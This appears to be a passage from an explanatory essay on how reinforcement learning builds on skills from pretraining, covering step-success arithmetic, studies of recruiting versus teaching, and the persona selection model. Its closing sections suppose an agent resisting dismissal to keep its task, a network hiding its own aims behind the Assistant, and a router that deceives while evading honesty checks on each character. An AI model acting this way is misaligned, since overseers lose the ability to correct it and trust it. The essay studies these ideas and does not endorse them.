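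### A task of 20 steps

Suppose a coding task takes 20 steps and any mistake ruins the attempt. The model gets each step right with the same probability, independently of the others, and training samples 64 attempts.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success in 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 10²⁰ | practically zero |
| 0.5 | 1 in a million | 0.006% |
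| 0.8 | 1.2% | 52% |
| 0.95 | 36% | practically certain |

When the chance of success per step is 0.8, training has about an even chance of producing a successful attempt to reinforce. If it then raises the chance per step to 0.85, 3.9% of attempts succeed, and at 0.9 about 12% do, so each improvement makes the next one easier. At 0.1, even a billion attempts would almost certainly all fail and earn the same reward, so the reward couldn't distinguish the attempts that came closest.

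Two models that differ only moderately after pretraining can therefore end up far apart after reinforcement learning. The calculation also shows how much a habit of checking could help. A model that gets 80% of its steps right but notices and fixes half of its mistakes behaves like one that gets 90% right, and it succeeds about ten times as often as it would without checking.

### The reweighting formula

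Developers often combine the reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model produces attempt y, π(y) the new probability, and R(y) the reward. Training then maximises

E[R(y)] − β E[log(π(y) / π₀(y))], with y drawn from π,

where β sets the size of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. Setting the derivative to zero, with the constraint that probabilities sum to one, yields

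π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β).

The new probability is proportional to the old one times a factor that grows with the reward. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers in control theory and reinforcement learning had derived this form years earlier, and those who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

If a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, the formula multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). With β = 0.2, that factor is about 148, which raises a 1.2% success rate to 63%. With β = 0.1, the same model ends above 99%. A model that starts with a success rate of one in 10²⁰ would still almost never succeed at either setting.

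The formula also leaves the proportions among equally rewarded attempts unchanged. Suppose a base model produces nine hasty repairs that pass the tests for every careful one that passes. The ideal trained model passes far more often, but its passing repairs still include nine hasty ones for every careful one. In this sense, the mix of hasty and careful repairs among those that pass comes from pretraining, while reward affects how often the model passes.

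*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a response with zero probability under the starting policy still has zero probability after reinforcement learning, and that as β shrinks the policy concentrates on the best responses among those the starting policy allows. This rules out very little new behaviour, because a language model normally gives every token some probability. The practical obstacle is finding a first success, which the formula doesn't cover because it describes only the ideal end point.

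The formula also treats each task separately, whereas a network uses the same weights for all of them, so practice on easy problems can make success likely on hard ones that the starting model almost never solved. Some developers drop the penalty altogether, in which case the formula doesn't apply.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, show how a network can form new reasoning steps by combining rules it learned in pretraining. They pretrained a small network on an invented grammar whose rules rewrite strings one step at a time. One rule turns "ae" into "c", and another turns "bc" into "a". They then rewarded the network only for reducing a long string to the right final symbol. Some problems needed more single steps than the 256-token limit allowed. During this training, the network began to merge rules, for example turning "bae"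 directly into "a". Merged steps became more frequent after about 5,000 rounds and outnumbered single steps by about round 12,500.

Nobody had shown the network a merged step, so reward did more than select among solutions it had already learned. But every merged step combined rules from pretraining, and the researchers report that merging depended on how pretraining had organised those rules. Another copy, trained only on its own successful attempts, improved quickly and then levelled off. It also learned the invalid steps that some of those attempts contained. Reinforcement learning suppressed many of these steps by comparing successes with failures on the same problem.

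A model that can carry out each step of a solution may still never produce the whole solution, as Qu (2026) shows in *Primitives and Paths*. In experiments with three small language models, some that reliably performed every step didn't improve under reinforcement learning because they never sampled a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples that combined the steps was enough to get learning started. Similarly, in Men and colleagues' recipe worlds, models that knew all the short tasks almost never completed a long one.

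Reinforcement learning adds little when pretraining has already prepared a model thoroughly. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) varied the number of hard problems in a model's pretraining data. Reinforcement learning helped most when the data included some of these problems but not many. In that case, the share of even harder problems that the model could solve at least once in 128 attempts rose by more than 22 percentage points.

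### The persona selection model

The scarcity of successes explains why training needs something to start from, but not why it would start from agent models. Marks and colleagues give reasons for their persona selection model, the proposal that later training refines one of the many characters a base model can simulate. They call this character the Assistant, and users of the finished product mainly interact with it.

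Marks and colleagues' first reason for expecting reuse is that models may learn little that is fundamentally new in later training. For example, pretraining data includes both good and bad code, and a base model that can write good code often writes worse code because that is more common in the data. Later training then only has to make the good code more likely. They cite evidence for and against this view. One study found that language models struggle to learn new encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data. Another found that small pretrained models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch.

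They also cite evidence from inside the network. Tools that split a base model's internal activity into separate features usually still work after the model is trained further, and in one study fewer than 1% of features were specific to the further-trained model. However, they warn that inherited features may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is. Counting features also doesn't measure their importance, since a few new ones could change how the model uses all the rest.

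The second reason is the flexible "meta-agency" described earlier. They add that chat training is narrow. Almost all of it is dialogue, and it rewards behaviour that a helpful, knowledgeable person could plausibly show, so the model has little need for any other source of agency. Command-line work is less like conversation, but a human engineer could plausibly have typed most of the commands.

Their third reason is that learning tends to adapt existing structures, as evolution did with vertebrate forelimbs. This is only an analogy, but the way networks learn makes the claim plausible. Training changes a network in small steps. It immediately strengthens a mechanism that already produces some successes, but doesn't reinforce a half-built alternative until it works.

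The persona selection model is mainly about an assistant's character, and much of the evidence for it concerns traits such as flattery or malice. In one model studied in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), such traits formed within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Skill at long tasks may develop differently, so evidence that training reuses a trait is only weak evidence that it reuses a method of planning.

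Marks and colleagues expect the first reason to weaken as developers scale up later training. They are less sure about the preference for reuse, which might fail if developers train models for work that no human-like character could do, such as interpreting industrial sensor data or running hundreds of factories at once. Their impression is that the persona selection model did not become a worse guide to assistants' behaviour during 2025, when later training grew substantially, but they did not measure this.

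### Systems that learned to plan from reward alone

The programs that mastered chess and Go from random starting weights are the clearest evidence that planning doesn't have to come from human text, but they learned under unusually favourable conditions. Even beginners' games have a winner, as the comparison with AlphaZero showed. In self-play, the opponent also improves at the same rate as the learner, whereas the difficulty of a software repair doesn't adjust to the learner's skill.

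Developers can partly recreate these conditions by starting with short tasks. A model that gets half its steps right completes a five-step task about 3% of the time, so a batch of 64 attempts has an 87% chance of including at least one success. Once the model improves, developers can give it longer tasks. In principle, this could build planning skill that pretraining had not supplied. But a network with random weights would get far fewer than half the steps right.

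The game programs had nothing to reuse, so they can't show whether training builds a new mechanism when a usable one already exists. The chess-puzzle study is more relevant because its models had been pretrained and still seemed to learn something new. Chess puzzles require precise calculation, which written accounts of games rarely spell out. If premise 4 holds for only some skills, one would expect it to fail for skills like this.

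### Why one model improved and another did not

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, provide the most direct experimental support for premise 4. They gave two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

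Both models started with similarly low scores. After about 30 of the 250 training steps, Qwen began to write longer answers and improve quickly. It finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%. The starting scores couldn't have predicted this gap, so Gandhi and colleagues looked at how the models worked. They counted four habits:

- Verification: checking an intermediate result.
- Backtracking: giving up an approach that isn't working and trying another.
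- Subgoal setting: breaking the problem into smaller steps.
- Backward chaining: reasoning from the target back to the given numbers.

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama did, and more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters as Qwen.

To give Llama these habits before training it on reward, the researchers fine-tuned it on a small set of Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had instructed to use specific ones. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen if the examples included backtracking. Examples with no reasoning, or with meaningless filler of the same length, left it at 30% to 35%, so the benefit didn't come simply from writing more.

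In another version, every example used the habits but reached a wrong answer. After reinforcement learning, Llama did just as well as it did when the examples were correct. It had evidently learned the habits from the examples, and reward then taught it to use them correctly. This is close to what premise 4 requires, because a coding agent could also learn from human text how people check and revise their work, even if the text contains no solution to its task.

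When the examples included all four habits, training with reward increased backtracking and verification but reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. The last two look most like long-range planning, but Countdown has few steps, and a player can do well by trying many combinations. Reward kept the habits that worked in this game. Breaking the work into parts might matter more on a project that takes days, but the experiment can't show this.

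Finally, Gandhi and colleagues tested whether Llama could learn the habits from documents unrelated to the game. Verification and backtracking were uncommon even in the 200,000 documents they examined from two collections of mathematical web text. They then selected documents rich in the four habits, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. After reinforcement learning, this Llama performed about as well as Qwen. A control model trained on the same amount of similarly rewritten mathematics that contained few of the habits improved only a little.

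This experiment also gives some support to premise 3, since habits from general mathematical text helped with a different kind of problem. It is weaker evidence about human writing, because language models wrote the Countdown examples and rewrote the mathematical documents, and the study doesn't trace the source of Qwen's original habits. It shows that the right text can prepare a model to learn from reward, but that ordinary text may contain too little of it.

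### Later tests of the four habits

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, tested more tasks and controlled how many times each example went wrong and recovered. They started with models already trained to follow instructions, although they call their starting model a base model. They fine-tuned the models on solutions from a search program, then trained them on reward. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved after both stages.

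| Task and recoveries per example | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, none | 38.9 | 38.6 | 37.6 |
| Countdown, 1 | 69.7 | 59.4 | 63.0 |
| Countdown, 2 | 60.8 | 57.7 | 48.2 |
| Countdown, 3 | 32.4 | 31.4 | 44.4 |
| Sudoku, none | 14.4 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Sudoku, 1 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 23.4 |
| Sudoku, 5 | 28.9 | 32.1 | 25.2 |
| Sudoku, 10 | 0.0 | 28.0 | 26.9 |

Backtracking again made reward more effective on Countdown, and Llama benefited about as much as Qwen. The best amount of backtracking depended on the task. On Arc 1D, an easier puzzle about transforming a row of coloured cells, all three models did best with none, and Qwen2.5-3B solved 90.1%. So reinforcement learning doesn't always need the habit. The two zeros for Qwen2.5-3B on Sudoku suggest that results can vary greatly between runs.

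Reinforcement learning can fail when a model can't reach a correct answer, as happened with Sudoku. The models could earn a reward of 0.1 for using the right format and another 0.9 for a correct answer. With reinforcement learning alone, the reward stayed at 0.1, so the model had learned the format but not how to solve the puzzle. It also couldn't produce correct solutions for its own fine-tuning, and it began to make progress only after training on examples from the search program.

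Cai and colleagues also found that examples with wrong answers could still help on most tasks. But training almost stopped working when they paired each question with the solution to a different one. This limits what we can conclude from Gandhi and colleagues' results with wrong answers. A model can learn a useful habit from a failed attempt at a problem, but not from text that merely sounds like careful reasoning.

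*PersRM-R1* (2025) describes a possible counterexample. It trained a model to judge which of two replies better suited a particular user's style. All four habits appeared during reinforcement learning, whereas supervised training alone had produced only subgoal setting. The paper concludes that the starting model didn't naturally reason this way about personality. But that model was an instruction-tuned Qwen model, and Gandhi and colleagues had found the habits in a smaller Qwen base model working on Countdown. Reinforcement learning may have extended habits the model already had to a new subject, which would support reuse.

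All these studies involve puzzles or judgements that a model completes in one reply, so it never has to use a habit over hundreds of steps while its environment changes.

### Rewarding one reply or a whole episode

Developers can use the same method to reward single replies or long projects, but only training on long projects rewards a step for a result hundreds of steps later. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives a step-level version of the reweighting formula, in which each step's weight depends on the rewards that could follow it. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same form to agents, using an action's long-run value instead of its immediate reward.

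Suppose a user says that a laptop won't start. The model can guess at the cause or ask which lights are on. Initially it guesses 80% of the time and asks 20% of the time. A rater who sees only this reply gives the guess 0.6 and the question 0.3, because the question doesn't solve anything yet. Over the whole conversation, guessing leads to an average score of 0.5 and asking to one of 0.9. With β = 0.2, rewarding the single reply gives

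P(ask) = 0.2 × exp(0.3/0.2) / (0.2 × exp(0.3/0.2) + 0.8 × exp(0.6/0.2)) = 0.05,

and rewarding the whole conversation gives

P(ask) = 0.2 × exp(0.9/0.2) / (0.2 × exp(0.9/0.2) + 0.8 × exp(0.5/0.2)) = 0.65.

Rewarding single replies has made the far-sighted step of asking a question less common, but hasn't removed it. A different prompt, or later training on whole conversations, could make it common again. With a weaker penalty or much more training, the question could become so rare that training would seldom sample it. At β = 0.1, for instance, the model asks only about 1% of the time.

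Far-sighted reasoning often doesn't lower a single reply's score. If two replies get the same score and only one considers what might happen in a year, the formula leaves their relative frequency unchanged. Raters may even prefer the far-sighted reply. Someone who wants to renovate a house will probably rate a plan more highly if it deals with the wiring before the plaster. Training then immediately rewards the model for thinking far ahead on someone else's behalf. Single-reply training can therefore strengthen reasoning about distant results without ever rewarding the model for causing those results.

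A single reply can also contain a lot of work. In Countdown, the model tries one combination after another before it answers, and reward strengthens the backtracking that leads to a correct solution. An agent needs to backtrack in a similar way when a test fails. Cai and colleagues found that training on one puzzle sometimes improved performance on others, so the habit might carry over to longer work. A developer who rewards only single replies may still train some of the skills that long projects need, so keeping episodes short is a less reliable precaution than it seems.

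Training on long episodes directly rewards far-sighted steps, but it also requires a more capable starting model. If a task takes 200 steps and any mistake causes failure, a model that gets 95% of its steps right succeeds about once in 28,000 attempts. At 99%, it succeeds 13% of the time. Real tasks allow some mistakes, and developers can start with shorter ones. Even so, the longer the episode, the more the training depends on skills the model already has.

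None of this shows that a model trained on single replies uses far-sighted reasoning to choose its own replies. An excellent ten-year plan for a dairy is evidence that the model knows how to plan, but it may still have chosen each sentence because it made a good answer now. To test this, researchers could change the later consequences and keep the immediate situation the same. In the laptop example, they could tell the model either that the user will answer its question or that the conversation will end after its reply. If the model uses far-sighted reasoning, it should ask the question more often in the first case. If it asks equally often in both, it may only have learned that helpful assistants ask questions.

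## Tests of whether training recruits or teaches long-horizon skill

The puzzle experiments show that a model's existing habits affect how much it gains from reward, but not whether the trained model can do anything the starting model couldn't. To test that, researchers give the starting and trained models many attempts at the same tasks and compare which tasks each model completes at least once.

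### What repeated attempts can reveal

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Recruiting makes a model more likely to use an ability it already has. If training only recruits, the trained model should be well ahead on a single attempt, but the starting model should catch up with more attempts, because it has more chances to use the same ability. Teaching adds an ability the starting model lacked, so more attempts don't help it catch up.

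Suppose a starting model has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each of 60 problems and no chance of solving another 40. Recruiting raises the 10% to 50%. Teaching leaves the chances on those 60 unchanged and gives the model a 10% chance on 20 of the other 40. The table shows how many problems each model would solve on average.

| Attempts per problem | Starting model | After recruiting | After teaching |
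|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 30.0 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 34.2 | 59.8 | 45.6 |
| 64 | 59.9 | 60.0 | 79.9 |

The test is less clear when successes are very rare. If the starting model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, it has a 0.6% chance of solving the problem within 64 attempts and would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance. Training that raised its success rate to 50% would look like teaching at any k that is practical to run. Long tasks are especially likely to have this problem, since many steps have to go right in the same attempt.

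The debate began with mathematics problems that a model answers in a single reply, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025). *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) summarises this line of work as finding that the trained and starting models solve about the same share of problems when each is allowed many attempts, so reinforcement learning only makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. Later studies disagreed. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists one that found new abilities after longer training, one that attributed the gains to recombined skills, and one that attributed them to amplified habits.

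A different kind of experiment supports recruiting for school mathematics word problems. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 parameters of a Qwen2.5 model with 8 billion. The model then scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of these problems. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, the same as 26 letters of text, which is far too little to hold a method for solving word problems. Nearly all of the method must therefore have been in the model already.

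### When one search depends on another

Zhai and colleagues tested whether the same is true of agents. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they call a base model although it was already instruction-tuned, and gave it a search tool. Some questions needed two facts that the agent could look up in either order. Others needed a second search that depended on the first, such as finding out who directed a film and then looking up that director's nationality.

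The researchers trained one copy of the model with a reward for correct answers and another to imitate expert records, using the same 200 problems for both. Each model made 64 attempts at each test problem, with up to five rounds of interaction per attempt. As a control, they included mathematics problems without the search tool, since neither copy had trained on mathematics. The table shows how many problems out of 100 each model solved at least once, with changes from the starting model in brackets.

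| Test problems | Starting model | Trained on reward | Trained by imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 84 (3 gained, 3 lost) | 89 (5 gained, 0 lost) |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 (5 gained, 1 lost) | 85 (5 gained, 2 lost) |
| Two dependent searches | 77 | 81 (5 gained, 1 lost) | 73 (3 gained, 7 lost) |

On the dependent searches, the starting model and the reward-trained model were nearly tied on a single attempt, and the gap widened with more attempts. This is the pattern to expect if training teaches skill. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reward training enlarged the set of problems the agent could solve.

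The counts are too small to be strong evidence. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split at least as unevenly as five to one about 22% of the time. The imitation-trained copy, which had no training in mathematics, gained five mathematics problems and lost none, so a gain of five may be noise. The comparison between the two trained copies gives stronger evidence. Of the ten dependent-search problems that only one of the two solved, the reward-trained copy solved nine, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

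A model can fail a problem 64 times and still be able to solve it. A model with a 1% success rate has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts. If two identical models each succeed 2% of the time and each get 64 attempts, there is a 40% chance that exactly one of them solves the problem.

Zhai and colleagues' explanation for the gain sounds partly like recruiting. They report that reward shifted the model towards strategies it already sometimes used, and that the model improved mainly at using the text it found rather than at choosing what to search for.

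The researchers attribute the difference between the two trained copies to the learning signal, since both trained on the same problems. But the expert records may also have been hard to imitate. They were built from annotations marking the facts relevant to each question, so the "expert" had information about what to look for. A model that copies these records may search as if it had that information too, much as the trader's imitator acted without her private data.

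### Better recovery without better single steps

An agent that makes only two searches has little chance to recover from a mistake. Zhu and colleagues used longer tasks. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid with holes in it, in up to 70 moves. In DeepCoder-MT, it submits a program, sees which tests fail and revises it, up to ten times. In BFCL, it calls software tools, and in InterCode-SQL, it queries a database. On all four, models trained on reward continued to outperform their starting models as the number of attempts rose to as many as 128.

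This is better evidence for teaching than Zhai and colleagues' counts, though not proof. At each step, the sampling settings excluded the least likely tokens, which together made up about a tenth of the probability. If a solution needed one of those tokens, the starting model could not produce it in any number of attempts. Training might only have had to make that token slightly more likely, so that it was no longer excluded.

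The trained models' advantage depended on having enough turns. The next table shows the percentage of tasks Qwen3-4B solved within eight attempts, with a quarter of the maximum turns and with all of them.

| Task (maximum turns) | Starting model, a quarter of the turns | Trained model, a quarter of the turns | Starting model, all turns | Trained model, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (70) | 30.3 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 72.4 |
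| DeepCoder-MT (10) | 34.0 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
| BFCL (24) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 |
| InterCode-SQL (10) | 23.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |

If training had improved every step, it should also have helped when there were few turns. To test this directly, the researchers collected intermediate situations from both models' attempts, sampled 16 next actions from each model in each situation, and compared their average quality. On DeepCoder-MT, quality meant the share of tests that the submitted program passed. On FrozenLake, the researchers calculated how good each move was, assuming perfect play afterwards.

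The trained model chose better actions than the starting model in only 46.8% of situations on DeepCoder-MT and 42.8% on FrozenLake. After an error, it did so in 67.3% and 65.7% of situations. When both models continued from the same errors, the trained model completed 38.5% of the DeepCoder-MT tasks and the starting model completed 22.9%. On FrozenLake, the rates were 51.3% and 38.6%.

The researchers created most of these errors themselves, by making a random bad move or having a smaller model damage the program, and they describe the errors as proxies. They also tested 191 situations from BFCL in which one of the models had made a faulty tool call. The trained model corrected 41.4% of these faulty calls and the starting model 27.2%, so the advantage isn't limited to artificial mistakes.

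Better recovery from errors could produce the pattern in the table. Suppose an agent that is on track goes wrong on 20% of its turns, both before and after training. Once off track, it recovers with probability 0.1 per turn before training and 0.3 after it. The agent is on track after two turns 66% of the time before training and 70% after it. After ten turns, the gap is wider, at 35% and 60%. The trained agent is no less likely to go wrong when on track, but its advantage grows as the task goes on.

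But the step scores may underrate the trained model. In DeepCoder-MT, a program submitted to find out how a test behaves could be useful even if it scores badly. In FrozenLake, each step is scored as if all later play will be perfect, but an agent that sometimes slips might do better taking a longer route away from the holes. Douglas and colleagues made a similar point about goal-conditioning, which evaluates an action as if someone else would make the later choices.

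### How probable the starting model found the new behaviour

Zhu and colleagues also compared how much probability each model gave to the same text, using Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks with up to 50 turns each. The starting model gave the trained model's actions an average −log p of 12.20, compared with 10.25 for its own. The difference is a factor of about seven in probability, and the two distributions overlap considerably. The researchers conclude that the trained model's individual actions were still plausible under the starting model.

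For whole attempts, they added up the difference in log-probability over all turns:

Σₜ [log p_trained(responseₜ) − log p_start(responseₜ)].

The total was about 228 for the trained model's successful attempts and 26 for the starting model's. The first figure means the trained model gave its successful attempts about 10⁹⁹ times as much probability as the starting model did. The researchers suggest that training made the model more reliable at combining plausible actions into a long attempt. A starting model might give every step a reasonable probability and still almost never produce the whole sequence.

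The size of the larger number is less informative than it looks. On average, a model gives its own output more probability than a different model does, so the total should be positive for attempts that the trained model wrote. The total also includes the model's written reasoning, which the per-action figures leave out. A slight change in wording that adds 0.02 per token would add 200 over 10,000 tokens, even if the agent took the same actions. When the researchers compared attempts of similar length, the difference between the two groups was still about 186, which makes length an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out wording.

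The 26 attempts may be more informative because the starting model wrote them. Training apparently made some of that model's own successful approaches more likely, as we would expect if training recruits skill the model already has.

### Inherited steps, learned combinations

These results support a position between pure recruiting and pure teaching, in which the starting model can already perform most of the steps and learns from reward to combine them reliably. Suppose a coding model can already read an error message, undo an edit and try another file. It may still respond to a failed edit by making the same edit again. Training it to undo the edit instead adds no new action, but it can lead to success in an attempt that would otherwise have failed.

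The step comparisons and the recovery results are the main evidence for this position, and the likelihoods add a little. The position also fits earlier results from Men and colleagues and from Qu, whose models could often do every part of a task without completing the whole.

Even recovery wasn't entirely new, since the starting model could already correct more than a quarter of the faulty tool calls. The rise to 41.4% might mean that the model used an existing skill more often, or that it learned to recognise kinds of error it used to miss. The experiments don't show which.

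Rewarding only the outcome does little to discourage a careless first move when retries are plentiful, but it can teach better single steps when they are scarce. Zhu and colleagues tried a training variant called BudgetMix, which still rewards only the outcome but varies the number of turns allowed and tells the model how many remain. With a quarter of the usual turns, models trained this way did 7.5 percentage points better on average than models trained in the ordinary way, and single-step quality no longer fell.

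For premise 4, the middle position supports the modest version of the conclusion, that pretraining supplies useful parts and training with reward builds on them. It counts against the strong version, because reliability over many steps is a large part of an agent's competence and the starting models mostly lacked it.

### Ciphers, chess and the amount a model has to learn

The encryption study by Guo and colleagues (2025), which Marks and colleagues cite, suggests that later training adds little, while the chess-puzzle study by Donoway and colleagues (2025) suggests that it can teach a new skill. Both can be true, because a method may be hard but not impossible to learn when pretraining offers little to build on. Fine-tuning normally gives the model correct answers to copy, while outcome-based training can reward a correct answer only after the model finds one. Teaching chess moves by example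 is therefore only weak evidence that reward could teach an equally unfamiliar skill.

*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) gives another reason to think that small models know little chess. It tests how much ability can be drawn out of a model by placing learned vectors in front of the input, without changing the model's weights. A model with 70 million parameters needed about 512 of these vectors before its chess move predictions stopped improving. Even the best model tested, with 160 million parameters, struggled to produce legal moves. The paper suggests that the models may have no significant hidden chess ability.

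Counting what a model has to learn is a more general way to tell recruiting from teaching. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure for training on labelled examples. Before the model trains on each example, one records its loss on the correct answer, which is also the number of bits needed to encode that answer using the model's predictions. Let ℓᵢ be this loss on example i, n the number of examples, and L the finished model's average loss on new examples. The excess description length is

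EDL = Σᵢ ℓᵢ − nL.

Excess description length (EDL) adds up how far a model's loss during training exceeds its final loss, to estimate how much generally useful information the model learned from the data. Suppose two models each train on 1,000 examples, starting at a loss of 2 bits and finishing at 0.1. One stays at 2 for ten examples and then drops straight to 0.1, for an EDL of 19 bits. The other improves steadily across all 1,000, for an EDL of about 950 bits. Both models would get the same scores on a test given before and after training.

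Donoway and colleagues explain why one training example can sometimes be enough. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A single example shows which kind of reply is wanted, and the model already knows how to produce it. But if the model lacks several parts of a skill, it can't apply the skill fully until it has seen examples of each part.

*Bits That Count* applies this measure to tasks such as arithmetic, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning. It reports that drawing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts trained parameters instead. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered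 up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training several thousand to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it.

By these standards, the 13-parameter result for school mathematics looks like recruiting. For long-horizon skill, an informative experiment would measure how much a model must learn before it reliably recovers from errors. The EDL formula would need adapting, because a reward for a whole attempt doesn't provide a correct answer to encode at each step.

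### Separating human text from everything else

The agent experiments compare models before and after one round of training, but most of the starting models had already received other training after pretraining. Zhai and colleagues started with an instruction-tuned model. Zhu and colleagues list their models as Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, names that are also used for versions trained further after pretraining. A step that the agent inherited from its starting model may therefore come from this additional training rather than from pretraining.

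The tasks are also short compared with the 25-hour Codex run described earlier. Recovering from a wrong move on a grid doesn't show that an agent can abandon a software design after two days of work.

None of these studies removes goal-directed human text from pretraining, so they can't show whether that text supplied the steps. A direct test would train two models from random weights on equal amounts of text. One corpus would leave out stories, biographies, bug reports and other accounts of people pursuing goals, while the other would keep them and leave out a similar amount of other material. Both models would then get the same outcome-based training on long tasks. If the argument is right, the model trained on these accounts should need fewer attempts to become reliable, especially on goals unlike any in its corpus.

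Keeping the comparison fair would be hard. Removing bug reports also removes facts about software, so a model might fail because it doesn't know what a memory leak is. The researchers could rewrite those documents as plain descriptions, stating that a fault causes an error without mentioning the person who spent a week finding it. Ordinary program code is harder to handle, because people write it to achieve something and its structure often reflects their plan. Keeping the code leaves some goal pursuit in the corpus, but without it the model may be unable to attempt the software tasks at all.

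## Whose goals are pursued, and which human motives come with the method

People who write about pursuing goals usually write about their reasons too. A founder might describe in her memoir how she saved her company, and also say that she wanted to prove her father wrong. A model that learns from such accounts how to recover from a setback might learn only the method, or it might also pick up some of the motives.

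A method of pursuit is a way of achieving a goal, such as splitting up the work and checking each part. A motive is a reason for having the goal. Suppose the sisters with the dairy ask an agent to win back their supermarket contract. The agent may have learned from accounts of negotiators to find out what the buyer lacks, prepare a second offer and wait until the rival's contract runs out. It doesn't need the negotiators' desire for a bonus or their grudges, because the sisters supply the goal.

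Some dispositions can come from either a method or a motive. A negotiator can't win the contract if the sisters she works for dismiss her, so keeping her position is useful for almost any goal she might have. An agent might resist dismissal because characters in stories fear their own end, or because it has worked out that it can't finish its task if dismissed. Its behaviour could look the same either way, but training it on better stories would help only in the first case.

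### Where agency could sit

Marks and colleagues use "agency" to mean, roughly, having preferences about the future, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred result. They describe a range of views on where a trained model's agency is located. The operating-system view holds that the network only simulates characters, and that all aims belong to those characters, chiefly the Assistant. On this view, later training may add simple devices, such as a filter for sexual content, without giving the network any aims.

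The "shoggoth" view, named after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, holds that the network has its own aims, possibly nothing like human ones, and plays the Assistant to serve them. Marks and colleagues compare the network to an actor who wants better pay and makes Hamlet argue for it on stage. The network might stop playing the Assistant altogether in an extreme and unfamiliar situation.

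The router view is in between. Suppose a developer rewards a model for keeping users engaged. Training might produce a simple mechanism that switches to another character whenever the current one bores the user. None of the characters has to care how long the user stays, yet the system as a whole pursues engagement throughout the conversation.

A router could even deceive people without simulating a deceiver. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob, who doesn't know, whenever someone asks about those Olympics. In the second case, researchers who examined each character for dishonesty would find none.

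The views agree about most ordinary conversations but differ about less familiar cases.

| View | If developers change the character | In a situation unlike any in training |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | The aims change with the character | The Assistant does what such a character plausibly would |
| Router | Each character's aims change, but the choice of character still serves what training rewarded | The choice of character may stop serving that aim, but each reply still resembles some character's |
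| Shoggoth | The network's own aims stay the same | The network may pursue its aims without any character |

Marks and colleagues also consider a possibility that is not in the table. A network that simulates a whole story might turn a helpful assistant corrupt because the story's plot leads there, as in the television series *Breaking Bad*, even though the assistant never planned it. An agent's goal could then change during a long task without any character having had a hidden aim.

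Several findings place the Assistant among the characters the network learned in pretraining. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) had three open models play 275 roles and compared the models' internal activity across them. Marks and colleagues summarise the results as showing that the Assistant is close to helpful, professional human types, and that the direction separating it from other roles already exists in the base models. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that models trained further after pretraining can recognise when they are generating the text themselves, whereas base models can't. It concludes that any "self" such a model has is mainly the Assistant.

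Outside chat, trained models often go back to continuing documents. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual dialogue format, it continued the text as part of a data file for a programming notebook rather than writing a poem. The lack of any sign of strong aims here may be some evidence that the network has none of its own, but it could have aims that this prompt gives it no reason to act on. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations do much to decide between the views. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) adds that a model could in principle have dispositions that no psychological description fits, so finding characters in a network doesn't show that it contains nothing else.

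### When one bad habit brings others

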